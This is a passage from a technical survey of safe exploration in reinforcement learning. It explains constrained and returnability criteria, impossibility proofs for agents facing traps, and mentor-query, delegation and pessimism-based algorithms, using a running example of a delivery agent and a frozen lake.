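This probability averages over the agent's uncertainty about the environment, the randomness of its movements and the time of the recall. The chance of getting home can therefore fall below p at some moments if it is higher at others. The algorithm also replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home. Because p applies to each plan separately, the risk over a long expedition may be greater.

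States and actions cannot always be labeled safe or unsafe, because their safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. Suppose the ice breaks on 10% of crossings and the agent's probability of survival must be at least p = 0.8. Two crossings are acceptable, with an 81% chance of survival, but a third lowers it to 73%, which is below the threshold.

The system must also be able to identify a safe way back. Suppose a vehicle can return over either of two bridges and knows that exactly one will hold its weight, but not which one. A safe route exists, but the vehicle has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

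Planning with average probabilities can be even more misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rover can always climb a particular slope and a 50% chance that it never can. A model based on averages treats each attempt as an independent 50% chance, so ten attempts seem to have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The true chance is 50%, no matter how often the rover tries.

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is again NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with averages but subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition, which gives a lower bound on the true chance of return. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the most informative outbound policy that satisfies the stricter condition. The penalty makes the algorithm overcautious, and in one of their examples the penalty doubled the estimated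 chance of failure.

The agent needs a prior belief about the environment, and it must be able to learn about a place before going there. In the experiments, it could measure the height of nearby terrain. The delivery agent can see the lake from the depot but not how thick the ice is. If its prior belief gives the ice a 95% chance of holding, a safety level of 0.9 allows it to cross, even if the ice is actually thin.

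Returnability protects the agent against traps, but it doesn't protect the people around the agent. For example, a vehicle that runs over a pedestrian still meets the criterion if it drives home undamaged.

### Expanding a known safe set

Another group of methods starts from a few safe policies and gradually adds similar ones. In ActSafe, an algorithm that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present, a new policy joins the set if

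pessimistic cost of a policy in the set + largest possible difference ≤ budget

If a known policy has a cost of at most 2.5, and a new policy's cost could be at most 1 higher, the new policy's cost is at most 3.5, which is within a budget of 4. During the expansion phase, the agent chooses policies from the set for which its model's predictions are most uncertain. The results lower the pessimistic cost estimates, so more policies fit the budget and join the set. In the second phase, the agent uses the enlarged set to earn reward.

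With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. The agent has to know how quickly costs and movements can change when its actions change slightly. A frozen lake fits this assumption poorly, because ice that holds one load may break under a slightly heavier one. ActSafe may also miss the best policy if every chain of small changes leading to it passes through unsafe policies.

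The following table compares the criteria.

| Criterion | What it controls | What the agent must know | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero violation, Liu and colleagues | Expected cost of every policy it runs | A strictly safe policy | δ for the whole run; actual costs may exceed the budget on any day |
| Safe updates, Mestres and colleagues | Expected cost of each successive policy | A safe starting policy | A chosen probability for each update; actual costs may exceed the limit |
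| Anytime constraint, McMahan and Zhu | Actual cost at every step | Every cost that each action could have | None, if that information is correct |
| Returnability, Moldovan and Abbeel | Chance of getting home after a recall | A prior belief about the environment | 1 − p for each plan, if the belief is correct |
| Safe-set expansion, As and colleagues | Expected cost of every policy it runs | Some safe policies, and how quickly costs and movements can change | δ for the whole run; actual costs may exceed the budget |

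### The price in reward and computing time

A delivery agent that never leaves the depot meets every criterion in the table if waiting is safe and carries no penalty. Critics can therefore object that these criteria achieve safety through inaction. An agent that keeps to the slow route for 168 years seems to confirm this objection.

Caution can also help an agent explore. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a real 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter many craters but not get out. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps.

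| Explorer | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much, though no exploration was possible at a safety level of 1. The extra planning time hardly matters, because a real rover of this type needs about 15 minutes to drive 20 metres. The result depends on the terrain, since a safety condition would have had little to prevent on a plain with no craters.

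When an agent can recover from violations, caution usually lowers its reward somewhat. As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two small control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe never broke the constraint during learning, but its final reward was lower than that of a version without pessimism, which did break it. In harder tasks with camera images, they gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which it could break the constraint without a penalty. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than the other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. With only one physical robot, someone would have to supervise the warm-up or run it in a simulator.

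Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured a similar loss in a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Their method starts from a model with acceptable average harmlessness and keeps that average above a threshold during training. It adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective, so the penalty becomes very large as the margin approaches zero, and it limits each update to at most half of the margin. The guarantee also covers the slightly altered models it tests to choose each update, which earlier work had ignored.

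In a test of the safe method, the model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and its estimated safety margin stayed positive throughout. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of the models it went through were below the safety threshold. If the safe method ran for all 300 updates, with 1,024 answers per update and 256 simulated judges per answer, it needed about 79 million judgements of harmlessness alone to train only eight parameters. Because the threshold applies to an average, individual answers could still be harmful.

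Other recent work shortens the cautious phase. The regret bound for S-OPS is proportional to √T/d, where d is the margin of the policy the agent knows at the start. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses that policy to search for a safer one, without breaking the expected budget. Its bound is proportional to

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

where ρ is the largest margin that any policy has. A delivery agent whose known policy averages 3.9 street trips a day has a d of only 0.1, but taking only the slow route would give it a margin of 4. After a million days, without the other factors, the bound falls from 10,000 to about 250. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this dependence, apart from logarithms.

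Anytime constraints take much less computing time to solve approximately than exactly. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute to solve a random knapsack problem with 15 steps. They greatly reduced the number of states by rounding the running totals down to multiples of a small unit. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the true budget, but may exceed that budget slightly. With a tolerance of 10%, the approximate method solved a 100-step problem in two seconds.

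An operator who can't accept any overspending can give the same planner a slightly smaller budget. This may greatly reduce the reward, since a budget of 3.9 can't cover a toll of exactly 4. In random tests of the planner, however, it earned similar rewards with either budget, even in the worst trial. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later extended efficient approximation to a wider class of constraints.

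Doing most of the learning before deployment also reduces what an agent must give up to stay safe at every moment. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) train a policy on existing data and, during use, adjust only a few numbers, the totals the policy should aim for. With so little left to learn, the agent can find nearly the best settings while staying safe with high probability. But the data must already exist, and if nobody has ever driven onto the lake, they contain no direct evidence of whether the ice will hold.

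## Proofs that some guarantees cannot be had

An agent with no evidence about whether the ice will hold can't get any by reasoning harder, and the only experiment it can run may be fatal. Theorists have used this problem to prove that no algorithm can meet certain guarantees. Most of the proofs are short enough to check by hand. They also show which assumption makes the guarantee impossible, and an operator can sometimes remove that assumption.

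### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which.

Suppose the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 otherwise, and the agent goes left with probability p. It has seen nothing that depends on where Heaven is, so p is the same in both cases. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if Heaven is on the left and pT if Heaven is on the right. The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin achieves exactly T/2, and no method can guarantee less. Later observations don't help because the agent can't go back.

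A safe alternative lowers the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose the delivery agent has no cost budget, so it can earn 1 per parcel on the fast route. Crossing the lake earns 1.5 per parcel if the ice is solid, but sinks the vehicle if the ice is thin. An agent that first crosses after s of the T parcels has a regret of 0.5s on solid ice and T − s on thin ice. Twice the first regret plus the second always equals T, so the larger of the two is at least T/3. Over a million parcels, every strategy therefore has a regret of at least 333,333 in one of the two cases.

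The argument assumes that any error may be permanent, that the agent knows nothing about the actions beforehand, and that it has nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues classify earlier work by which of these assumptions it drops. Most researchers assume the agent can recover. Some give it prior knowledge, such as a safe policy, and a few let it ask for help. Measuring regret only from the states the agent has reached also avoids the impossibility result, but it also counts an agent in Hell as a success.

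An irreversible choice can also prevent learning without doing any damage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two hidden bits, each 0 or 1. The agent's first action reveals one of the bits, and every later observation is zero. Suppose the delivery agent can inspect the ice at either the north shore or the south shore before snow covers both. If it inspects the north shore with probability s, it can only guess about that shore the rest of the time. Its worst-case chance of being wrong is therefore (1 − s)/2 for the north shore and s/2 for the south shore. These add up to one half, so no policy can learn both bits reliably. A second inspection, of the other shore, would bring both errors to zero.

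### An agent that must try everything

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turn this warning into a theorem. They prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in any computable environment ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as desired. It can contain traps and change its rules over time, and it need not ever restart. "Optimal" again means only that the agent's expected future reward approaches the most it could still earn from where it is.

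Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the "No Heaven" assumption, the discounted average of the agent's expected future rewards must not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its discounted future.

Suppose the ice holds for nine trips and the delivery agent then stops crossing, although it keeps passing the lake.

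1. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth crossing and then pays the maximum reward forever.
2. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must hold there too.
3. Since the agent never makes a tenth crossing, it has the same experience in both environments.
4. Each time it passes the lake in the imagined environment, it could earn a future average of 1 by crossing. Its own average stays below 1 by some fixed amount, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

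The agent therefore has to cross infinitely many times. The same reasoning applies to every computable way of acting for a fixed number of steps in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

If every attempt at a dangerous sequence of actions carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps trying forever is certain to be destroyed. It can avoid this only if, after some point, it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen, because an agent that can't harm itself in any way can't do much else either.

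The theorem holds for any event the agent's history could record, not only the agent's own destruction. For example, a pedestrian's death also either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The proof does not establish when the disaster will happen. If dangerous attempts become increasingly rare, the agent may well survive its first million steps. Knowing that disaster has probability one in an endless run is therefore of little use to an operator who plans to retire the agent by then.

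Even so, the result is more troubling than the failure of a regret bound, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than sublinear regret and already dooms the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

The theorem depends mainly on the requirement to succeed in any computable environment. If the designer can rule out worlds where one more crossing brings endless reward, the agent no longer has to keep trying. Dropping the No Heaven assumption is less useful. An operator could promise the agent nearly maximal rewards forever so that it had no reason to explore, but this would amount to freezing its policy. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and accepting that he might be missing out forever by never trying it.

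### Priors that contain traps

A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. It explores only when the expected gain in reward exceeds the expected loss.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the change never happening, 1/4 to its having happened from the start, and the rest to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that earning 0.5 forever is worth 0.5, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth

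0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the change will never come is now 102/103, so another attempt is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

It is better to stop. If the change comes at step 1,000, the agent will keep earning half of what it could, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues still find its behaviour reasonable.

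Bayes-optimality doesn't make regret small, however. Kosoy points out that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm can make its average regret per step go to zero as the horizon grows, even if regret is averaged over the prior. For example, if the ice is solid with probability q, the delivery agent's expected reward for crossing is 1.5q per parcel, so a Bayes-optimal agent crosses if q is above 2/3 and otherwise stays on the road.

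| Probability of solid ice | Bayes-optimal choice | Expected regret over 1,000,000 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never cross | 5,000 |
| 50% | Never cross | 250,000 |
| 95% | Cross at once | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | Cross at once | 1,000 |

No policy has a lower expected regret under these priors, but every figure in the last column grows in proportion to the number of parcels. At 95%, one agent in 20 sinks with its first parcel. Bayes-optimality is therefore a way of choosing between risks, and it is only as good as the prior. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard in general, so practical agents would have to approximate one.

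Kosoy also notes that some priors with traps are learnable. They must let the agent gather enough information in a way it knows in advance to be safe. If the delivery agent could drill into the ice from the shore in the time it takes to deliver ten parcels, it would know whether to cross, and its regret would be at most 15, however long the run. Kosoy suggests looking for priors of this kind, where the agent starts with actions that are safe under every hypothesis and learns from them which other actions must be safe. The agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic when resolving it would risk a large loss.

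### Safe actions that teach nothing

The drill works because a safe action provides information about a dangerous one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a result for the case where no safe action provides such information. In each round, the learner chooses an action, observes the losses, and receives a noisy measurement of how its action compares with a safety limit. Every action must be safe with high probability. The learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and its regret is measured against the best action that is safe in every round.

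They show that regret is at least cT after T rounds if the learner starts with a set of actions that has three properties:

- Every action in the set is safe.
- For each action outside the set, some possible safety rule makes that action unsafe but agrees with the true rule on every action inside.
- Every action in the set loses at least c more per round than the best safe action.

Even perfect measurements of the actions in the set would not show whether an action outside it is safe. The learner can't leave the set without breaking its safety guarantee, so it loses at least c in every round.

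Suppose the delivery agent may take only actions it can show to be safe, and it starts with only the slow route. The slow route earns 0.6 per parcel, and crossing solid ice would earn 1.5. Slow trips give no information about the ice, so the agent never crosses. If the ice is solid, it loses 0.9 per parcel, or 900,000 over a million parcels. Allowing a small probability of failure barely reduces this loss. If the agent may cross thin ice with a total probability of at most 1%, it also crosses solid ice with a probability of at most 1%, because the two situations look the same until it crosses. Its expected regret when the ice is solid is still at least 891,000.

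Safe learning can be impossible even when the safety rule is simple. For example, a machine might have several dials, with its danger equal to a weighted sum of their settings. The operator doesn't know the weights, and the only setting known to be safe has every dial at zero. The sum there is zero whatever the weights are, so an operator who stays at that setting learns nothing about them, however many readings they take. Sridharan and Yoo use the mathematical equivalent to show that a rule can be easy to learn in general but impossible to learn safely.

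If the operator may also turn each dial slightly, they can learn the weights from these small movements and calculate which larger settings are safe. For linear rules of this kind, Sridharan and Yoo obtain a regret bound proportional to √T/b, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of dials. Here b is the size of the range known to be safe at the start, so halving that range doubles the bound. This works because the operator can infer the safety of large settings from that of small ones, which might not be possible with ice.

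The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to relax the constraint. If the total excess only has to grow slowly, the learner can try any action that might be safe, and the bad starting set no longer matters. For linear rules, both regret and total excess grow roughly as √T. As with OptCMDP, the bound also holds for hard violation. But the setting assumes that one round has no lasting effect on the next. If an agent has only one vehicle, a guarantee that allows occasional violations also allows one that sinks it.

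### Too few questions

An agent can avoid testing actions itself by asking a mentor who knows which ones are safe. But Plaut and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This holds even if the agent may assume local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from another situation raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

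Suppose the delivery agent must choose between a north road and a south road, and the air temperature determines which one is safe. The temperature is scaled from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The proof divides this range into many narrow bands, and a coin toss for each band decides which road is safe there. The risk on the wrong road rises from zero at the edges of each band to a small peak in the middle, so the safe road can change from one band to the next without breaking the assumption. An answer about one band therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

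With a million parcels, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the proof uses about 31,600 bands. At least 97% of them never receive a question, so the agent can only guess there and is wrong about half the time. The wrong road carries a risk of at most 16 in a million, and half that on average, but about 484,000 wrong choices bring the total risk to 3.8. This leaves the agent with only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 100 million parcels and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about four in a million, while the mentor would have been certain to survive both runs.

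The proof sets the number of bands to the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of parcels, which lies between those two numbers. If there were too few bands, the agent could ask about all of them. With as many bands as parcels, the peaks would be so low that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60% chance of surviving.

Longer runs therefore need ever more complicated patterns. Learning theorists measure this complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a class of policies contains every possible combination of actions. Here the VC dimension equals the number of bands, so it grows without limit as runs get longer. The agent can ask the mentor rarely and still have a chance of catastrophe that approaches the mentor's if the VC dimension is finite, no small range of situations is too likely, and the agent knows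 the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to.

Local generalisation, or something like it, is also necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can guarantee this while asking few questions, even when the VC dimension is finite.

### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can refuse a task. In each round, the agent sees its situation as a point in space, whose distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The agent then either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy earns a positive reward at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

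Their first theorem concerns an agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do because they begin by trying every option. If the average distance from the origin is infinite, some reward function gives this agent infinite expected regret. The proof sets the reward for committing to 1 minus L times the distance. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the expected regret from the first round alone is at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.

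The average loss can be infinite even when large losses are rare. Suppose L is 1 and the distance exceeds d with probability 1/d for every d above 1. In nine cases out of ten, the distance is at most 10 and the agent loses no more than 9. The remaining cases include losses so large that the average is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment doesn't help, nor does committing with a fixed probability. The agent has to consider how unfamiliar the situation is. If either the average distance or the largest possible loss were finite, the expected loss from one careless commitment would be finite too, though it could still be unacceptable.

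But an agent can't always learn by being careful. In the other theorem, every situation lies at a distance T from the origin, where T is the planned number of rounds. Liaw and Plaut compare a good world, where committing always earns 1, with a bad one, where it earns 1 − LT. Both are consistent with everything the agent knows about the origin, and abstaining doesn't reveal which world it is in.

Suppose a fair coin picks the world, L is 1 and T is 1,000. If the agent ever commits, it loses 999 on its first attempt in the bad world, so its regret averages at least 499.5 over the two worlds. If it never commits, it misses out on 1,000 in the good world, so its regret averages 500. Any mixture of the two strategies also has an average regret of at least 499.5, so the regret is at least that large in one of the worlds. In general, this regret grows in proportion to T.

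The theorem depends on situations becoming less familiar as the planned run gets longer. If they come from one fixed distribution, only a small share lies beyond any sufficiently large distance, and Liaw and Plaut obtain sublinear regret with a cautious algorithm. The sublinear growth rate gives an operator little assurance about a single run of 1,000 rounds in which the agent faces only unfamiliar situations.

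### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Most of these proofs show that for every algorithm there is some environment where it does badly. They don't show that every algorithm does badly in most environments, or that a particular operator faces a bad one. The Mars rover in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, for example, explored well because it could measure slopes before driving onto them. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues instead applies to any true environment that satisfies No Heaven, but only to agents that must be prepared for every computable environment.

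The two-road example becomes much easier if the agent knows that the north road is safe below a single temperature threshold and the south road is safe above it, even if it doesn't know the threshold. It then asks the mentor only when the temperature is between the highest at which it knows the north road is safe and the lowest at which it knows the south road is safe. After n parcels, this gap averages about 2/n of the temperature range, so the expected number of questions grows only logarithmically. With a threshold in the middle of the range, the agent asks roughly 27 questions in a million parcels and never takes the wrong road.

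The agent's safety now depends on there being only one threshold. If the north road also became dangerous in a narrow band of low temperatures, the agent could take it at those temperatures without asking.

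## Guarantees that rely on a mentor or on abstaining

The delivery agent can't find out by itself whether the ice will hold, but it could ask someone who knows the lake. The answer gives it evidence about a dangerous action without anyone having to try it, so the impossibility proofs for agents that learn alone no longer apply. Plaut and colleagues use this idea in their 2026 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* paper on irreversible dynamics. They prove the first guarantee of sublinear regret for an agent that is never reset and faces traps and infinitely many states. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

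In this model, the agent sees its state and decides whether to ask the mentor. If it does, the mentor shows what they would do in that state before the agent acts. The agent learns only from these answers and never observes a reward. It starts with no knowledge of the environment but knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

### Keeping up with the mentor

Their first goal is survival alone. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the survival probability calculated earlier. The agent's regret is the expected value of

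log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

where both products use the states that the agent reaches. If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of survival and the agent's give 98%, the regret is ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01.

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues subtracted one product from the other. The result is close to the logarithmic regret when the mentor is good, but it understates the agent's shortfall when the mentor is bad. If the mentor's chance of survival is 1% and the agent's is 0.5%, the difference is only 0.005, but the logarithmic regret is 0.69.

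The logarithm is infinite if any payoff is zero, so the bound for this version assumes that even the worst action leaves some chance of survival. The bound is divided by that chance, so a 1% chance makes it 100 times larger. An additive version avoids this problem by summing the differences between the payoffs, which measures the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's. The later steps of the proof use the additive version. The target for both versions is subconstant regret.

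### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

The agent can't ask at every step, so it has to apply old answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues again assume local generalization, so the mentor's choice in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Formally, for any two states s and s′,

|payoff in s of the mentor's action for s − payoff in s of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

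The agent runs a default algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. Before following a prediction, it searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the answer.

In the earlier choice between a north road and a south road, the state is the air temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.3, ε is 0.0001, and the default algorithm predicts "north". If the mentor once chose the north road at 0.30005, the agent takes that road. The prediction may still be wrong, but with L = 1 it adds at most 0.00005 to the risk. If the nearest stored "north" is at 0.4, the agent asks the mentor, even if it has a stored "south" at exactly 0.3. The rule therefore limits the added risk of each mistake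 to Lε.

### Three reductions

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. For example, let T be 100 million steps, with one state dimension and L = 1. The agent knows that the mentor's policy is either to go north when it is cold and south when it is warm, or the reverse.

1. The first reduction starts with a standard algorithm that learns the mentor's choice after every step. In this example, it makes at most one mistake. The new algorithm asks at random, with probability k/T at each step, and learns only from those answers. It may repeat a mistake about T/k times before an answer corrects it. If k is one million, the expected number of mistakes is at most 100.

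2. The second reduction adds the rule about unfamiliar states. With ε = 0.0001, each of the 100 mistakes adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 0.01. Unfamiliar states lead to roughly 1/ε = 10,000 further questions for each road, which is few compared with the million random ones.

3. The third reduction moves from survival to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent sees neither payoffs nor rewards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound of 0.01 therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. By using transition probabilities as payoffs, the proof shows that the agent's chance of being in any given set of states stays within about 0.01 of the mentor's. Since rewards are at most 1, ending up in worse states costs at most 0.01 per step, or one million over the run. The mistaken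 actions themselves cost at most another 100.

The total regret is at most 1,000,100, or about 1% of the highest possible reward. It includes both the state-based and action-based regret described earlier, so it counts the loss from falling into a trap. An agent that stayed safe by never leaving the depot would also fail, because it would not reach the states the mentor reaches.

The result solves a problem that the same group left open in 2024. They had shown how to avoid catastrophe while asking the mentor few questions, but not how to also earn a high reward. The final theorem requires only the transitions, not the rewards, to satisfy local generalization.

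### What the rates mean for 100 million steps

With n state dimensions, the total added risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The regret in reward and the number of questions are both proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table below calculates these for T = 100 million and compares them with the 2024 algorithm, using only the leading powers of T without constants or logarithms.

| State dimensions | Total added risk | Steps with a question | Total added risk, 2024 | Steps with a question, 2024 |
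|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.002 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.6% | 0.03 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 22% | 0.19 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 43% | 0.42 | 65% |

For the newer algorithm, the second column is also the average regret in reward per step. This algorithm queries the mentor less often than the 2024 algorithm but has a somewhat higher risk.

Results get worse in higher dimensions because the agent needs stored answers near every state it might meet. In one dimension, 10,000 intervals of width 0.0001 cover the whole range. In ten dimensions, the algorithm uses a much coarser ε of 0.19 but still needs about 19 million cells to cover the space. Reducing the risk to 0.01 in ten dimensions would require a planned run of 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples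 could improve the rates considerably, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking the mentor.

The omitted factors can also make the bound useless. In the two-policy example, a learner with full feedback makes at most one mistake, no matter how an opponent chooses the states. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best such learner. It is infinite for a single unknown temperature threshold, because the opponent can keep picking temperatures on which the remaining policies disagree. The VC dimension d is only 1, and the theorem still applies if no small range of temperatures is too likely. But the risk bound then includes a factor of d log T, which is about 18 here. This factor raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.18 in one dimension and from 0.43 to about 8 in ten dimensions, where it guarantees nothing about survival.

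The agent must also know the length of its run. According to the paper, this requirement can be removed by a standard doubling trick, in which the agent plans for a short block of steps, then for one twice as long, and so on. This works for totals that are allowed to grow, but it can't make the total added risk go to zero, because any risk from the first blocks stays in the total. In one dimension, using only the leading powers, the bound on added risk is 0.032 for a first block of a million steps and 0.027 for the next block, and the sum of the bounds over all blocks approaches 0.2.

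Computation is another obstacle. The version of the algorithm for finite VC dimension keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the whole class. When the answer to a random question contradicts a policy, the algorithm multiplies that policy's weight by about 0.37 and then rescales all the weights. By a bound in the 2024 paper, a sufficiently fine list might need up to (41T)^d policies. For T = 100 million, that is 4.1 billion policies if d = 1 and about 17 quintillion if d = 2. The paper presenting the algorithm describes it as not ready for practical use.

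### Delegating to an advisor

In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for delegative reinforcement learning in environments with traps. In this setting, the agent can let an advisor act in its place at any step while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value and that they have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state.

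The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action could lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the delivery agent considers two equally likely hypotheses: either the ice is solid and the advisor crosses on one delegated trip in ten, or the ice is thin and the advisor never crosses. A single crossing by the advisor proves that the ice is solid, and from then on the agent crosses every time. It thus earns more than the advisor, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. After 44 delegated trips without a crossing, the probability of solid ice is below 1%. If the agent discards hypotheses at that level, it stops considering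 the lake. If the ice is in fact solid, the agent only misses a shortcut.

Kosoy discounts reward, so the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces the run length. Counting only the leading powers of the horizon, a horizon of 100 million gives a regret of one million, again 1%, but only about 100 delegations. The regret bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, three actions and an advisor who takes the best action just over 10% of the time, the 1% becomes at least 74%, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

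A sane advisor can also be hard to find when danger is already approaching. If every hour of delay adds to the chance of disaster, the advisor loses long-term value unless it takes the best action immediately. The agent's settings depend on the discount factor, so this algorithm also requires a horizon known in advance.

### Pessimism about new events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows much more general environments, where what happens next may depend on the entire history. The agent has a prior over a countable list of world-models. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

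The agent decides whether to ask by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculating how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts in the agent's place if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

The safety theorem covers any event that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect, such as the first crossing of the lake. One of the agent's world-models matches the true world until somebody crosses, then gives zero reward forever. Until then, every observation fits this model as well as the true one. If β is high enough to keep the model under consideration, crossing has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

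The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the model in which the event ends all reward)

If that prior probability is one in 100,000, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the evidence makes the true model and its variant more probable. If the variant's probability rises to one in 1,000, a β of 99.999% is enough.

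The designer doesn't need to describe the catastrophe, or even know about it. But the first delivery to a new street is also unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent treats it the same way as a catastrophe. A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

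Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Like asymptotic optimality, the reward comparison does not count an earlier fall into a trap against the agent. The safety theorem addresses such falls, but only for a high enough β. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

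*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, a preliminary paper from April 2026, adds a growth rate for regret to this line of work. Its agent has several mentors and achieves sublinear regret against the best of them, while exploring under their guidance less and less often. The safety result is similar to Cohen and Hutter's. If a simple enough rule can recognise an event, the agent's own policy doesn't cause that event before a mentor has.

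### Asking for a trial run

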